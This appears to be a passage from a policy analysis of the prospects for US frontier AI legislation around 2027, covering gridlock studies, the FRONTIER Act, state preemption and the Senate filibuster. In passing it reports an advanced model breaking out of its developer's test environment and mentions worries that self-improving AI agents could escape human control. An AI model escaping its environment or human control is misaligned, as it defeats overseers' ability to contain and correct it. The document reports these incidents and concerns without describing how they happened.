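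The attacks of September 11 explain much of this. Eight of the 35 salient issues in 2001–02 arose directly from them, and Congress and the president acted on all eight. About 12 of the other 27 issues went unresolved, a score of 44%. That is close to the score for 2009–10, which was nearly 30 points lower than the 71% that followed. A shock can push legislation through a divided government quickly, at least when the parties agree about what the threat is. It is harder to know whether a serious AI incident would produce the same agreement, because some likely responses, such as halting a company's models, would divide the parties in a way that authorizing force against Al Qaeda did not.

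Public attention on its own reduces gridlock only a little. From 1947 to 2012, the average gridlock rate was about 43% for issues with five or more editorials and 54% for issues with just one, and the margins of error overlap.

Binder acknowledges that her scoring is generous. Congress traditionally renewed highway programs for about six years at a time. In 2012 it passed a two-year renewal that did nothing about long-term funding, and she still counted the issue as resolved. By the same rule, a law requiring only limited disclosure would count as action on frontier AI even if the editorials had called for licensing. Her use of *New York Times* editorials may also make some Congresses look more gridlocked than a conservative paper's editorials would, because the *Times* editorial board may care about issues that a Republican Congress does not want to address.

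### A longer record

Mayhew's period contains only 22 Congresses, and a Democratic president faced an opposition Congress only in 1947–48. Researchers have tried to address this by including earlier years. Joshua Clinton and John Lapinski's *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994* (2006) used a statistical model to combine many raters' judgments into a significance score for each law, so that no single newspaper or historian decides which laws count as significant.

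Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer (2017), in *Divided Government and Significant Legislation*, compiled a list of significant acts from 1789 to 2010. Unified control was associated with one additional significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth. The twentieth-century figure is a little above the three extra Sweep One laws that Howell and colleagues found, which makes it less likely that their result was an accident of the postwar years. But Ansolabehere and colleagues also found that party control cannot explain the broad historical changes in how much significant legislation Congress passes, and much the same is true of the shorter postwar record.

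A four-law advantage for unified government is real, but it is spread across taxes, health, defense, transport and every other subject. Most subjects therefore get no new landmark law in a given Congress, whether government is unified or divided.

### Why unified majorities don't pass more

Removing the veto that divided government gives the opposition adds only a few laws. Keith Krehbiel's "pivotal politics" model attributes this to supermajority rules, which still apply when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency. Consistent with this, Curry and Lee (2026) calculate in *Congress as Problem Solver* that over the past 50 years the average bill that became law had the support of 78% of the House and 77 senators. For important laws, the averages were 70% of the House and 77 senators. In a typical Congress, every important law wins the votes of at least a tenth of the minority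 party.

Curry and Lee also looked at what majority parties set out to do, updating the data from their book *The Limits of Party* (2020). They identified 312 priorities from 1985 through 2024, using the opening speeches of every House speaker and Senate majority leader and the bills given the low numbers that leaders reserve for priorities, H.R. 1 to 10 in the House and S. 1 to 5 in the Senate. Congress enacted a law on 152 of them, or 49%.

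Curry and Lee then traced how each success came about. In 54% of the 152 cases, the majority began with a partisan proposal and dropped its contentious parts to win votes from the other side. In 33%, it sought broad support from the start. It passed a law over the minority's opposition, without significant concessions, in only 14%, or about 21 laws in 40 years. Those laws made up 7% of all the priorities the majorities had listed. Curry and Lee find no trend in these patterns, even though the parties grew further apart.

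A majority that wants a frontier AI law should expect to bargain with the minority party even if its party also holds the White House. Curry and Lee find, however, that a president with unified control typically gets one or two important laws without any minority support, such as the 2017 tax cuts, the 2022 health care and climate package and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. All three passed through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster, so unified government has its clearest advantage in passing a kind of law that could hardly include a testing or reporting requirement.

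The 49% success rate may be misleading when applied to AI, because leaders choose their priorities partly because they think they can get something passed, and a modest law on the subject counts as a success even if little of the original bill survives. Still, if Democratic leaders give an AI bill one of the reserved numbers in January 2027, that would be a promising early sign, since bills with those numbers have a much better record than ordinary bills.

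### The latest Congresses

Recent legislative output looks poor under both divided and unified government. In 2023, with a Republican House and a Democratic Senate and president, Congress enacted 34 laws, according to The Conversation's *Is this the least productive Congress ever?*. By the end of 2024 that Congress, the 118th, had produced by far the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, as Axios reported in *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The unified Congress before it enacted 365, below the average of almost 390 for the last ten Congresses, according to Washington State University's *Congress has been historically unproductive. How did we get here?*.

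Lawmaking stayed below its old pace even under unified government. In 2025, Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and President Trump signed 60 laws, by the count of The Donut (2025). The year also included a 43-day government shutdown, the longest in American history, according to WRTV's *Congress wrapped*.

These totals are a poor guide to major legislation because most laws are minor and Congress now tends to combine many measures in one bill. The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* points out that the few laws of 2025 ran to 1,976 pages. Curry and Lee find that Congress today enacts at least as much legislation by volume as it did in the 1980s and 1990s. Older research by Howell and colleagues found that divided government increases the number of minor laws, but the divided Congress of 2023–24 passed exceptionally few laws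 of any kind.

The 118th Congress is an imperfect model for the 120th. House Republicans spent much of 2023 fighting over who should lead them, and every spending deadline set the House against the Senate. Vanderbilt University's *Legislative gridlock did not stop lawmaking* (2025) describes a study by Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, who have tracked the effectiveness of individual lawmakers back to 1973. They found that members of both parties, across the ideological range, still got their initiatives into law in 2023 and 2024. For a narrow AI provision that can be added to a larger bill, this finding is more relevant than the total number of laws.

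### From a rate to the odds on one bill

The studies estimate how many laws a Congress passes, but a forecaster wants the chance that one particular law passes. The simplest way to convert one to the other is to assume that a law has a steady rate of passage throughout a Congress, because sponsors keep trying and opportunities keep coming up.

If that rate adds up to λ over two years, the chance that nothing passes is e^(−λ). Call the chance of passage under unified government p, so that 1 − p = e^(−λ). Now suppose that divided government cuts the rate by a fraction r. The new total is λ(1 − r), and the chance of passage becomes:

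Chance under divided government = 1 − (1 − p)^(1 − r)

Take a bill with a 30% chance under unified government, and a 30% cut in the rate:

1 − 0.7^0.7 ≈ 0.22, or 22%

The next table does the same for other starting points. Its columns use the 24% cut implied by the coefficient for landmark laws, the rounded 30% from the abstract, and the two ends of the 95% range.

| Chance under unified government | Rate cut by 6% | Rate cut by 24% | Rate cut by 30% | Rate cut by 39% |
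|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 24% | 22% | 19% |
| 50% | 48% | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| 70% | 68% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

Someone who thinks the bill will have only one chance to pass could simply cut the starting probability by 30%. A 30% chance then becomes 21%, almost the same as the rate formula gives. The difference is larger for likelier bills. With a 70% starting chance, the rate formula gives 57% and multiplication gives 49%.

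The table also shows that a bill's starting chance of passage, in the first column, matters far more than the size of divided government's effect. If a bill starts at 30%, the smallest plausible effect lowers its chance to 28% and the largest lowers it to 19%. Disagreement about whether the bill should start at 10% or 50% makes a bigger difference, and studies of party control can't settle it.

### Why the average can mislead for one bill

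The 24% is an average over bills that divided government hurts badly and bills that it does not hurt at all. Edwards and colleagues' figures make it possible to separate them. Let q be the chance that the president ends up willing to accept a bill. Then:

Chance of passage = q × (chance if the president accepts) + (1 − q) × (chance if the president opposes to the end)

Under divided government the two chances in their data were 48% and 6%. Presidents supported 63% of important bills, which gives:

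0.63 × 48% + 0.37 × 6% ≈ 32%

Under unified government, bills had a 46% chance of becoming law with the president's support and an 8% chance over the president's opposition. Presidents supported 88% of the bills, so the overall chance was about 41%. The overall chance under divided government, 32%, was roughly a fifth lower, entirely because presidents opposed more bills.

There is no reason to use the average value of q for a single bill. A bill with a 90% chance of being accepted by the president would have a 44% chance of passing a divided Congress. With a 10% chance of acceptance, it would have a 10% chance of passing. The president's position can therefore change a bill's chance of passing more than fourfold, while the switch from unified to divided government changes the average chance by about a quarter.

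These rates are rough. They come from bills that had mostly reached committee hearings, so they would overstate the chances of a bill that nobody has taken up. And because the researchers counted reluctant signatures as support, the 48% is probably somewhat too high and the 6% somewhat too low. But that coding suits this use of q in one respect, because a forecaster needs to know whether Trump would sign a given AI bill once it reached his desk, perhaps with preemption of state laws added or emergency powers removed, not whether he favors new AI rules today.

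Bills are also more likely to pass in a new president's first two years. In Edwards and colleagues' regression, the number of failed bills for each one that passes is 0.65 lower in those years. Under unified government, it falls from 1.70 to 1.05, which raises the passage rate from 37% to 49%. Under divided government, the passage rate rises from 29% to 35%. A president who takes office in January 2029 would have this advantage, but Trump will not have it in 2027 and 2028.

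## What the frontier AI bills require and where their supporters disagree

The proposals in Congress range from government testing to emergency powers over individual models, and the hardest argument about them concerns state law. In 2025 Republican leaders twice tried and failed to block state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. The leading bills of 2026 would instead impose federal duties on developers and take away some of the states' power to regulate. People who want strict rules for frontier AI disagree about whether to accept that trade.

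### Two failed attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would qualify for budget reconciliation. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

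The margin overstates senators' opposition to the ban, since Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Still, Republicans apparently could not find even a simple majority for a ban without federal rules.

House Republican leaders then looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws without help from Congress. Under the order, the Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and states whose laws the Commerce Department judged too onerous could lose some broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI law later that month.

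### The state laws at stake

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

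New York's law, the RAISE Act, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's officials can order a developer to fix a model or stop its release, so both laws would be at strength 1 on the three-level scale as federal laws. Illinois passed a related law in 2026.

### The June draft

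Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of the trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Auditors would have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

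In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but not their use. The restriction went well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. Her office said the state frontier safety laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call found nothing in the bill to distinguish that from preemption.

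The draft met Democratic opposition in the House within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry criticism of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

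### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a shorter bill limited to frontier models. As introduced, the bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is covered | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
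| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government; report on risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess safety continuously, with reports at least every six months |

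Revenue alone is a poor measure of danger, since a company can train a powerful model before it sells much. The bill therefore sets a low revenue threshold for large developers and relies mainly on its spending test to identify them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover developers who learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

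The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model helped someone develop or release a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in ways that amount to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaped control. The licensed verifier judges whether the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could pass while remaining quite dangerous.

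The emergency powers are much stronger than these duties. The secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order suspending a model for up to 45 days, even before making the written finding required for a 90-day order. The secretary would not have to warn the company first if the danger was too close to allow it. An order could cover a model that the company used only internally, as well as later models trained largely on that model's outputs. The company could demand a hearing, but courts could not review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. Defying an order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

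If negotiators removed the emergency section to win the president's signature, the bill would fall from strength 3 to strength 2 at most.

The emergency section would also restrain the executive branch, because it would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls like those that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 would be unenforceable if officials imposed them mainly because they feared an imminent catastrophe. Developers might well prefer emergency orders to improvised ones, since the emergency orders would come with deadlines and hearings.

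Enforcement of the FRONTIER Act would depend heavily on the administration in office. Under secretaries at the Commerce Department normally need Senate confirmation, but the commerce secretary would appoint this one without it. The bill creates the post only through a clause in its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* casts doubt on whether a new office would do better than the department's existing AI center, which has lost senior staff.

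A reluctant department could also delay the strictest duty, which would require very large developers to hire a verifier within a year after the government first licensed one. Suppose the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027. The licensing rules would be due by December 28, 2027. If the department met that deadline and licensed a verifier the same day, these developers would have until December 28, 2028, to hire one. If it never licensed a verifier, the duty would never begin.

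State attorneys general provide some protection against this. They could sign up to receive incident reports and sue developers for the same fines the federal government could seek. But if the U.S. attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause, and a federal settlement could end it.

### Support for the bill

Three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia) sponsor the bill. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, 2026, but the committees still have the July text.

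The sponsors give different reasons for supporting the bill in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Franklin emphasizes that it would leave startups alone, while Houchin points to an incident that week in which an advanced model broke out of its developer's test environment. Subramanyam calls the bill imperfect and says Congress needs one that can pass and be signed into law.

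Narrowing the preemption won over at least one critic. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but backed the new bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. In Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill by far the best on AI safety introduced anywhere. Sponsors fill press releases with praise, so the reservations in this one are more informative. Bullock said passing the bill still looked like "a pretty heavy lift", and several of the other groups asked for changes.

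ARI was less enthusiastic. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. The second objection is only partly right, because any member of the public, including a developer's employee, could report an incident to the under secretary confidentially, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections against retaliation, so an employee who reported an incident might lose their job.

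### The other proposals

The SAFE AI Act, which would let states set stricter rules, is still an outline. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune negotiated a bill during 2026 with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan describes its terms, citing a Reuters report based on accounts from aides and others close to the talks. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and had published no text by mid-September. Cruz had already canceled one committee vote, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

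Cruz and Thune were writing the Senate draft, and both were discussing a power to block models. This is notable because Cruz had led the fight for the ten-year ban on state laws, and Thune was leading a Republican majority under a president who opposed new rules. Their interest makes it more plausible that some Republicans would vote for a strong law, at least if it also overrode state laws, but it doesn't show that they would vote for one over the president's objection.

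Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for its tests, possibly including a model's code and weights. Developers that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A year after introducing the bill, the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

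The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is hard to grade. Like a licensing law, it would bar a company from releasing a model without going through the program. But the company would not have to pass the program's tests, only take them, and the department could not order it to fix problems the tests found. The bill is therefore at strength 1 on the three-level scale, although handing model weights to the government is a far heavier burden than publishing a safety plan. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could lead to a stronger law later.

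The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require a switch that lets a developer slow down, suspend or shut down a model. Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering its use, according to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

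| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Strongest power | Largest fine | Stage reached | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Commerce can suspend a model for 90 days at a time | $10 million per violation per day | In two House committees | 3 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | $20 million per day | Introduced in the House | 3 |
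| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Government can block release of an unsafe model | Not published | Under negotiation in September 2026 | 3 if the blocking power survives |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers must submit models for government testing | At least $1 million per day | Introduced in the Senate | 1 |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Federal minimum standards | No bill text | Outline | Too early to grade |

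Every proposal in the table has sponsors from both parties, and none had passed either chamber by early December 2026. Three of the five include some power to halt a model, which is the most ambitious category on the scale. But no lead proposal would require a company to prove a model safe before every release.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Suppose California wanted to require developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, starting in 2030. If federal law sets a floor, California can add the stricter deadline. If federal law sets a ceiling, the federal 72-hour deadline applies everywhere, and California has to persuade Congress to change it.

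The FRONTIER Act would bar states from going beyond federal requirements on what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The clause does not obviously stop them from requiring a kill switch, because a shutdown mechanism is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

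The July bill is much narrower than the June draft, but it is worse for the states in one respect. Its clause has no expiry date, while the June ban would have expired after three years.

The bill could also leave a gap, because state laws on the three subjects would lose their force on enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Congress could add a sentence to do this. The bill also bars state laws that impose "new" obligations, and a state could argue that its existing laws are not new. The sponsors clearly intend to displace existing laws too, but a court would have to decide.

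Supporters of a ceiling argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of audits and reporting deadlines would add cost without adding much safety. They also argue that the federal government knows more than any state about biological weapons and foreign hackers. Their political argument is that Democrats who refuse to offer a ceiling may get no law at all, because a ceiling is the main thing that companies and many Republicans want from a federal law.

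Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Under a ceiling, whatever Congress agreed on in one year would govern developers, possibly for decades. If the federal agency decided not to enforce the law, states could not make up for that with their own rules. This argument is strongest when the administration dislikes the law it is supposed to enforce, which could easily happen in 2027 and 2028.

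Some opponents would accept a ceiling under certain conditions. ARI says federal law should displace state rules only for the specific function Congress has taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to meeting the first condition. It also grants developers no general immunity, although it protects the licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

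The dispute divides Republicans because the party favors both light regulation and state power, which conflict here. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah have defended their states' right to regulate AI, while Cruz and the House leadership wanted a national standard. Among Democrats, Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam accept a ceiling in exchange for federal duties, while Beyer and Jacobs prefer a floor. Peters and Jacobs both represent San Diego, so local interests explain little of this split. States are divided mainly by whether they have frontier AI laws that a federal law could override.

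### Who should test the models

The bills' supporters also disagree about who should carry out the tests. The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire private verifiers licensed by the government. Supporters of this approach, such as Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, say competing verifiers can update their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its rules.

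ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should test models first and gradually hand the testing over to independent testers, because no independent market for it exists yet. Klobuchar likewise said that any Senate agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would assign all of the testing to a federal department.

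Under the private model, a verifier that depends on fees from a few large companies has a reason to please them. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by revoking the license of any verifier that wrongly clears a model with unacceptable risks. But the Act also grants near-total immunity from lawsuits, which removes another reason to be careful. Under the government model, Congress may not fund enough experts to do the work. Either model could work under a committed administration but is unlikely to work well under a hostile one.

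### Companies and campaign money

Developers disagree with one another, and their positions have changed over time. In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By 2025 it wanted a single national standard and urged California to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as complying with state rules. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed California's SB 53, though it said it would prefer a federal standard.

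Both positions make commercial sense. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law that requires one, and it gains if competitors have to do the same. Any company selling in every state benefits from a single set of rules. So a law that combines disclosure with a ceiling on state rules is probably the easiest kind for the industry as a whole to accept, while mandatory audits and blocking powers would burden it much more.

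Campaign spending reflects the same split. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that favors a national standard and light regulation, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

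On the other side, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, in February 2026. In June, ARI, which Carson also runs, paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Spending like this can affect a bill even if it doesn't change who wins elections. A House member who sees one side spend millions against a state legislator, and the other run ads against a Democrat who compromised, has reason to avoid the subject. The several dozen members whose votes would decide a close question have not yet had to take the risk that the bills' sponsors have evidently accepted.

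### What polls measure

Large majorities support rules on AI, but most survey questions are too general to show which requirements people want. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That question is more useful than one about whether people are worried, because respondents had to weigh rules against slower development. But the result doesn't distinguish support for published safety plans from support for licensing.

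Another survey, conducted in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, comes closer to strength 3. In it, 64% of adults said companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. But respondents were judging a hypothetical system, and the word "superhuman" may have alarmed people who would not want the government to delay an ordinary product.

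Preemption on its own is unpopular. When the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and YouGov asked in late 2025 about blocking state AI laws through the defense bill, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. But the question didn't include anything in exchange. The FRONTIER Act combines preemption with federal safety duties, which are popular, and we can't infer what voters think of the package from polls about either half.

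### Who sets the agenda in January 2027

Members had little hope of passing any of these bills before the election. On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked their leaders to act urgently, as Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes. The group included lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the kill switch bill, but it did not choose among their proposals. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, had already signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after Election Day. Lieu was meanwhile urging Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Solender.

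After Democrats won both chambers, AI became an issue in their contest for Senate majority leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer of New York on November 12. A week later, Sen. Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation. He called for outside evaluation of models and proposed a Senate select committee on AI. He also wanted Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves without human control.

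Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control. He also proposed a joint House-Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with incoming committee chairs and promised comprehensive legislation, but did not commit to a particular bill.

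Schumer won on December 1 (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Twelve senators voted for Van Hollen (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). They had several reasons to want a new leader, so the result does not show opposition to stronger AI rules. Both candidates had promised to make AI a priority. Their more practical difference was over who would write the legislation, and Schumer's work with incoming chairs suggests that the existing committees will still write most of it.

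The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating the fastest way to establish guardrails. A special committee would bring experts and attention together, but existing committees rarely welcome a rival. In 2018 Frank Pallone, who was about to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that the House did not need a new select committee on climate change. Democrats created one in 2019, but it could only investigate and make recommendations, while other committees kept control of the bills. An AI committee with the same limits could spend much of a two-year Congress studying the subject before other committees started drafting bills.

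Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who supported Van Hollen, has proposed a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created that committee in 1946 and, unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she also called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building new data centers.

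A statutory pause would rate strength 3 and go much further than any bill in the table. It also conflicts with the bargain at the center of the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors promise to preserve American leadership in AI. Democratic leaders may have to decide early in 2027 whether to start with a bill that satisfies senators like Slotkin or one that Republicans have already helped write. Their 56 votes are enough to choose which bill to take up but short of the 60 needed to end debate on it.

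## The Senate's sixty-vote rule

Unless Democrats change the Senate's rules, Chuck Schumer will need Republican help to get any AI bill to a final vote in 2027.

### How a threat became enough

Senators today rarely have to speak to filibuster a bill, although the popular image, from the 1939 film *Mr. Smith Goes to Washington*, is of a lone senator talking until he collapses. As Greene (2026) explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, opponents can stop a bill without continuous debate by voting against cloture. They don't have to attend the vote, since absences don't lower the threshold. A majority leader who expects to fall short often doesn't schedule the vote, so many successful filibusters are never recorded.

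Before 1917 the Senate had no way to force an end to debate. That year about a dozen senators blocked Woodrow Wilson's plan to arm merchant ships by prolonging debate, and the Senate responded with a rule that let two-thirds of those voting close debate. Southern senators used the high threshold to hold up civil rights bills for decades. In 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold to three-fifths of all senators, although ending debate on a change to the Senate's own rules still formally takes two-thirds of those voting.

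Obstruction also became easier in the early 1970s, when Senate leaders began to run business on separate tracks, so that the chamber could set a filibustered bill aside and work on something else. This kept the Senate moving, but the bill's opponents no longer had to hold the floor. Senators filed 7 cloture motions in 1969–70, 44 in 1973–74, 139 in 2007–08 and 336 in 2021–22. The latest totals exaggerate the growth in obstruction of bills, because many of the motions concern nominations.

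Ordinary bills still face the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but nominations no longer do. Democrats ended the requirement for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, as Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) recounts. In September 2025 John Thune, the Republican majority leader, weakened the minority's power again so that the Senate could confirm lower-level nominees in groups. *The Accelerating Assault on Minority Rights in Congress* (2025) treats this change as part of a longer trend.

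### The pivot model

Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) sets out a model of supermajority rules. Applied to frontier AI, the model treats every possible federal policy as a point on a line from 0 (no rules) to 10 (full licensing). Each senator has a favorite point and, given two options, votes for the one closer to it.

The 100 senators can be ranked from the one who wants the strictest rules to the one who wants the weakest. If the 60th senator prefers a bill to having no rules, so do the 59 ranked above, and cloture succeeds. For a veto override, the deciding senator is the 67th. Krehbiel calls these senators pivots.

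Suppose the 60th senator's favorite point is 3 on a scale of strictness where current policy, with no rules, is at 0. This senator would prefer a bill at 5, which is two steps away, to no rules, which is three steps away, but would vote against a bill at 7. In general, a pivotal senator will support any bill less than twice as strict as their favorite. If the 67th senator's favorite point is 1, a bill that has to survive a veto must stay below 2. The president's opposition can therefore force sponsors to weaken a bill a great deal, even if it doesn't stop the bill from passing.

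The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no bill can change. When the president wants no new rules, its lower end is the 67th senator's favorite point. The upper end is the 41st senator's favorite point, because weakening a strict law also takes 60 votes, which would have to come from the senators ranked 41st to 100th. "No federal rules" is at the bottom of the line. It is inside the interval, and so can't be changed, if the 67th senator also wants no rules. If the president is willing to sign a bill, the 60th senator casts the deciding vote instead.

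The sixty-vote rule would also protect a law once Congress had passed it. Democrats will hold at least 41 Senate seats in 2027, enough to block a bill, so Republicans could not easily weaken a strict statute. If the law put a ceiling on state AI laws, defenders of the states would also need 60 votes to remove it.

If all 56 Democrats favor a bill more than any Republican does, the 60th vote comes from the 4th most favorable Republican and the 67th from the 11th. If three Democrats defect, those votes come from the 7th and 14th most favorable Republicans.

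| Senate | Democrats in favor | Republicans needed for cloture | Republicans needed for an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119th Congress, united Democrats | 47 | 13 of 53 | 20 of 53 |
| 120th Congress, united Democrats | 56 | 4 of 44 | 11 of 44 |
| 120th, three defections | 53 | 7 of 44 | 14 of 44 |
| 120th, six defections | 50 | 10 of 44 | 17 of 44 |

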